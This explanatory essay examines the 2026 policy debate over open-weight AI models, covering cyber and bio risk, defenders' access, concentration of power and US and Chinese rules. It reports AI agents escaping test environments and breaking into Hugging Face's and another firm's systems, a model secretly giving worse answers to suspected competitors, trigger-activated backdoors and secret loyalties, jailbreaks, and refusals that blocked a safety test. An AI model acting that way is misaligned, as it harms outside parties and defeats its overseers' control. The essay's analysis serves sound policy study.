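In July, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar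 ability, and that relying on a few closed models gives a few companies control of the technology.

Restrictions on open-weight models may mainly help the companies that are already ahead if capability stays concentrated whatever governments do. Even then, open release may give small actors the capability to cause serious harm, if they need only a fixed level of it. GLM-5.3, for example, came from a large company and trailed the best closed models, but it still broke into six versions of Firefox.

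Nearly everybody in the dispute has something to gain. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which signed the letter, can earn money by renting out the chips that run open models. Everyone's motives are so mixed that they don't help much in choosing between the arguments.

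### The danger of releasing strong cyber models

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that its release seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His *The Defender's Window* argues that every company has old flaws and forgotten permissions that AI makes easier to find. Repairing them takes time, so OpenAI had been giving its strongest hacking abilities to trusted defenders first. An open-weight model of similar ability ends that head start by making such abilities available to everyone at once.

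Brockman's main evidence is an accident at his own company, OpenAI. During a test of hacking ability, its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems by combining previously unknown flaws with login details leaked online. Brockman concedes that OpenAI had underestimated its models.

The accident shows that current models can break into a real company, but it adds little to the case against open weights. The system that broke in belonged to OpenAI, a closed developer, and Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate. As Artzi mentions, Hugging Face could hold OpenAI responsible, which is one argument for closed models. If an anonymous user of GLM-5.3 stole someone's files, the victim would have no such company to hold responsible.

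The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

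Closed models have weak safeguards too. Researchers at Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those models for every user, whereas Z.ai can't fix copies of its model on other people's machines.

Brockman didn't ask for a ban. He spent most of his post advising companies on how to protect themselves, and OpenAI signed the open letter. Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban. In a July statement, Amodei wrote that banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, because the criminals who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

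### Defenders who need the same models

Saxe thinks restriction harms defenders more than attackers. According to Saxe, attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developer can monitor what they do and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and train it further for attacks. Limits on closed models would therefore mostly restrict honest users.

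The published attacks partly contradict this. All three attackers known to have used their own AI rented it from companies, but they did so before GLM-5.2 was available.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai's promise of an "open shield" rests on a similar idea. The idea is right for widely used software such as Firefox but works less well for a program that only one hospital uses. Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

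Defenders most need open weights when closed models refuse to help them, as happened to Hugging Face, or when approval takes months. Faster approval and fewer mistaken refusals would solve part of this problem without helping attackers, but a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company would still want a model on its own machines.

Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His main example is biology. A capable enough model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. The ability to design a pathogen also helps defenders less than the ability to find software flaws, because finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it, while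 designing a pathogen doesn't make anyone immune to it.

Saxe also warns against depending on Chinese models. He asks readers to imagine that 80 percent of AI work in democracies runs on models under the Chinese government's indirect control, and that these models execute commands on everyone's servers. He accepts that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers, but thinks the danger of depending on Chinese ones "dramatically outweighs" this. Just Security similarly expects that closing American open-weight development would lead universities, start-ups and governments around the world to use Chinese models instead. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

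This argument is a good reason to have American open-weight models, but a weak reason to publish the models that are best at writing exploits. A company that wants a trustworthy model to manage its servers needs it to be good at managing servers, not at writing exploits. Developers may be able to separate the two skills to some extent, since Kimi K3 matched GLM-5.3 on a general index but was much weaker at writing exploits. Saxe also gives no numbers to support the comparison of the two dangers.

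### Concentration as the greater risk

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument about power in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Governments were then considering licences for powerful models. Howard argued that licensing would leave only large companies and governments with full access, and that this imbalance would become more dangerous as AI became more powerful.

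Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, now makes a similar case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies are deciding who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. Anthropic, for example, adopted a policy under which its model could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. It reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

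He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, because aviation and medicine improved when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but have little access to the best systems.

Amodei replies that AI tends to concentrate power because results improve with resources, and that open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). Google's share of compute supports his argument. It had roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could run about 50,000 times as many copies of a downloaded model as a group renting a hundred H100s.

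Open weights still limit the leading developers' power over their customers. The June order that switched off Anthropic's models would not have affected a business running its own copy of GLM-5.3, and that business can also refuse a price rise. This protects customers from a supplier's decisions but doesn't give them as much power as the supplier.

Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would give scientists frontier-scale compute and state-of-the-art models. He accepts that it wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets. He doesn't call for openness at all costs, and most of what he wants could be done without letting strangers download the strongest models, because a commons could check who its members are. It would need far more money than existing public programmes provide.

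### Whether large compute holders are the most dangerous users

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took the worry about power further in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that people who seize power normally need many others to obey them, including soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. Because AI systems can be copied, somebody with a capable enough model and enough computing power could replace many of those people with systems that don't refuse. 80,000 Hours summarises the argument in *AI-enabled power grabs*.

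The paper describes three ways this could happen. A company's leaders could use their own models to take control. A military commander or foreign government could make AI weapons obey only them. An elected leader could use AI surveillance and policing to crush the opposition. The plotters might also train secret loyalties into models that everybody else trusts. Anthropic has shown that a model can behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour, and that the hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety training.

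A criminal with a hundred chips could do none of this, so the worst possible misuse may come from the people with the most computing power. Restrictions on open weights leave those same people in charge. But concentrated computing power alone doesn't make them the greatest danger, because the danger also depends on how likely they are to attempt such misuse and succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five large compute holders has a one in 10,000 chance each year of seizing a country, and that small groups carry out two attacks a year, each harming 100 people. The chance of a takeover is then about one in 2,000 a year. Its expected harm exceeds that of the attacks if it would harm more than 400,000 people, as a coup in any sizeable country would. If each holder's chance is only one in ten million, the takeover would have to harm more than 400 million. The number of chips somebody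 owns is almost no evidence of which probability is closer to the truth.

The probability depends on laws, outside inspection, employees who might object and competitors who might resist. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using broadly similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025. A company with twice as much compute as everyone else combined would be far more worrying, even if the industry's total share stayed the same.

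Two of the paper's three routes also depend more on public office than on chips. A general needs control of the army's AI systems, no matter who owns the data centres. For this reason, Amodei most fears an authoritarian government with the best model in the world. He notes that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and never publishes, which no rule on open weights would affect.

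80,000 Hours recommends spreading powerful capabilities among several stakeholders as a check, but warns that wide distribution also has risks. Courts, legislatures, auditors and rival companies could get access even if the public does not. Its other measures, such as monitoring how companies use models internally and inspecting models for secret loyalties, apply directly to the leaders. Open weights help with inspection only if the published model is the one the powerful actor uses.

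Defences against small attackers can increase the power of those who lead in AI. A 2025 forum post criticises *AI 2027* and similar forecasts for ignoring open models, which give terrorists and hostile states the abilities of last year's best models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that the leaders' vastly better AI would probably discover and stop any group building a biological weapon, especially if it had access to American intelligence data. He said he wasn't confident of this. If he is right, people would be safer from small groups because someone else had unprecedented powers of surveillance, which would also be very useful for a coup.

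### What US rules cover

Federal controls on AI models largely leave out open-weight ones. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The June 2026 order applied to two closed models from one company.

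The administration then agreed on a voluntary review framework with leading developers. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Fortune (2026) reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check the thresholds or see who gets early access.

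The US government has not stopped people from downloading Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put the models' developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. It was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public bodies can buy.

The United States reviews closed models, which their developers can withdraw, but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after publication. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta. During a security test, its closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a mistake by the testing company and altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It makes little sense to exempt a model from review because its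 weights will be published, since publication makes mistakes harder to correct.

One practical argument for the exemption is that American officials can't make Z.ai submit a model, and rules that bound only American developers could push users towards Chinese models. MacCarthy would reduce this problem by requiring safety tests for any model sold in the United States, which would also give Washington something to bargain with in talks with Beijing.

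China's own policy may matter more, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that in July Xi Jinping both encouraged openness and demanded "security and controllability", and thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

### Whom each instrument reaches

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
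|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Everybody waiting for that model | Anyone who can get a similar model elsewhere |
| Vetted partners first | Approved defenders and their customers | Defenders without approval or a security supplier |
| Testing before release | Developers who agree or whom the law can compel | Developers abroad, and models already published |
| Limits on downloads | Law-abiding companies, hosting sites and cloud providers | Anyone with a copy or a foreign host |
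| Investment in resilience | Defenders who get money, tools or staff | Owners who never repair their systems |

Delaying a model's release holds attackers back only until another developer publishes an equivalent. A six-month delay gains only two months if a competitor publishes after two. Z.ai's two-week delay was shorter than Firefox's typical patch gap used to be. Open models already lag behind closed ones by longer than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months and argues that closed models could be used in that time to warn people and help them prepare. Amodei wants to lengthen the lag by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation.

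Releasing a model to vetted partners can help small organisations indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes putting the company's hacking models into the products and services of security firms. A clinic that already pays such a firm may benefit without applying for access itself. If a developer will soon publish a model's weights, however, early access gives partners a head start but doesn't keep the model from anyone after publication.

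Testing is useful only if somebody acts on the results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but Z.ai had already published the model. Testers also need to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, since an attacker will remove them first. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that limited cooperation between the United States and China is possible because biological weapons threaten both countries.

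Limits on downloads would reduce harm more than their critics admit, though less than MacCarthy hopes. He compares them to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals ignore them. A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model and American cloud companies to stop running it, which would probably deter impulsive or unskilled people. But a determined group could still copy GLM-5.3 from an external drive and rent chips abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks that controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The limits would also have denied Hugging Face the use of GLM-5.2 when the company was under attack.

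Resilience is the only measure on the list that works whichever model the attacker has. Saxe wants companies to fix exposed administration pages, logins without a second step, and outdated software. The attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 relied on the first two. Brockman had a publicly available model check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. His site was very simple, and he could judge whether the changes were sensible. A hospital with hundreds of connected machines needs people who can do the same, so OpenAI calls on AI companies to give poorly funded defenders of critical infrastructure money, training and hands-on help.

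Defensive work is much slower in biology than in software, because it means stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders and preparing vaccines. Delaying the release of a model with dangerous biological capabilities by a year would therefore be more useful than delaying a model that writes browser exploits for the same time, provided governments spent the year preparing.
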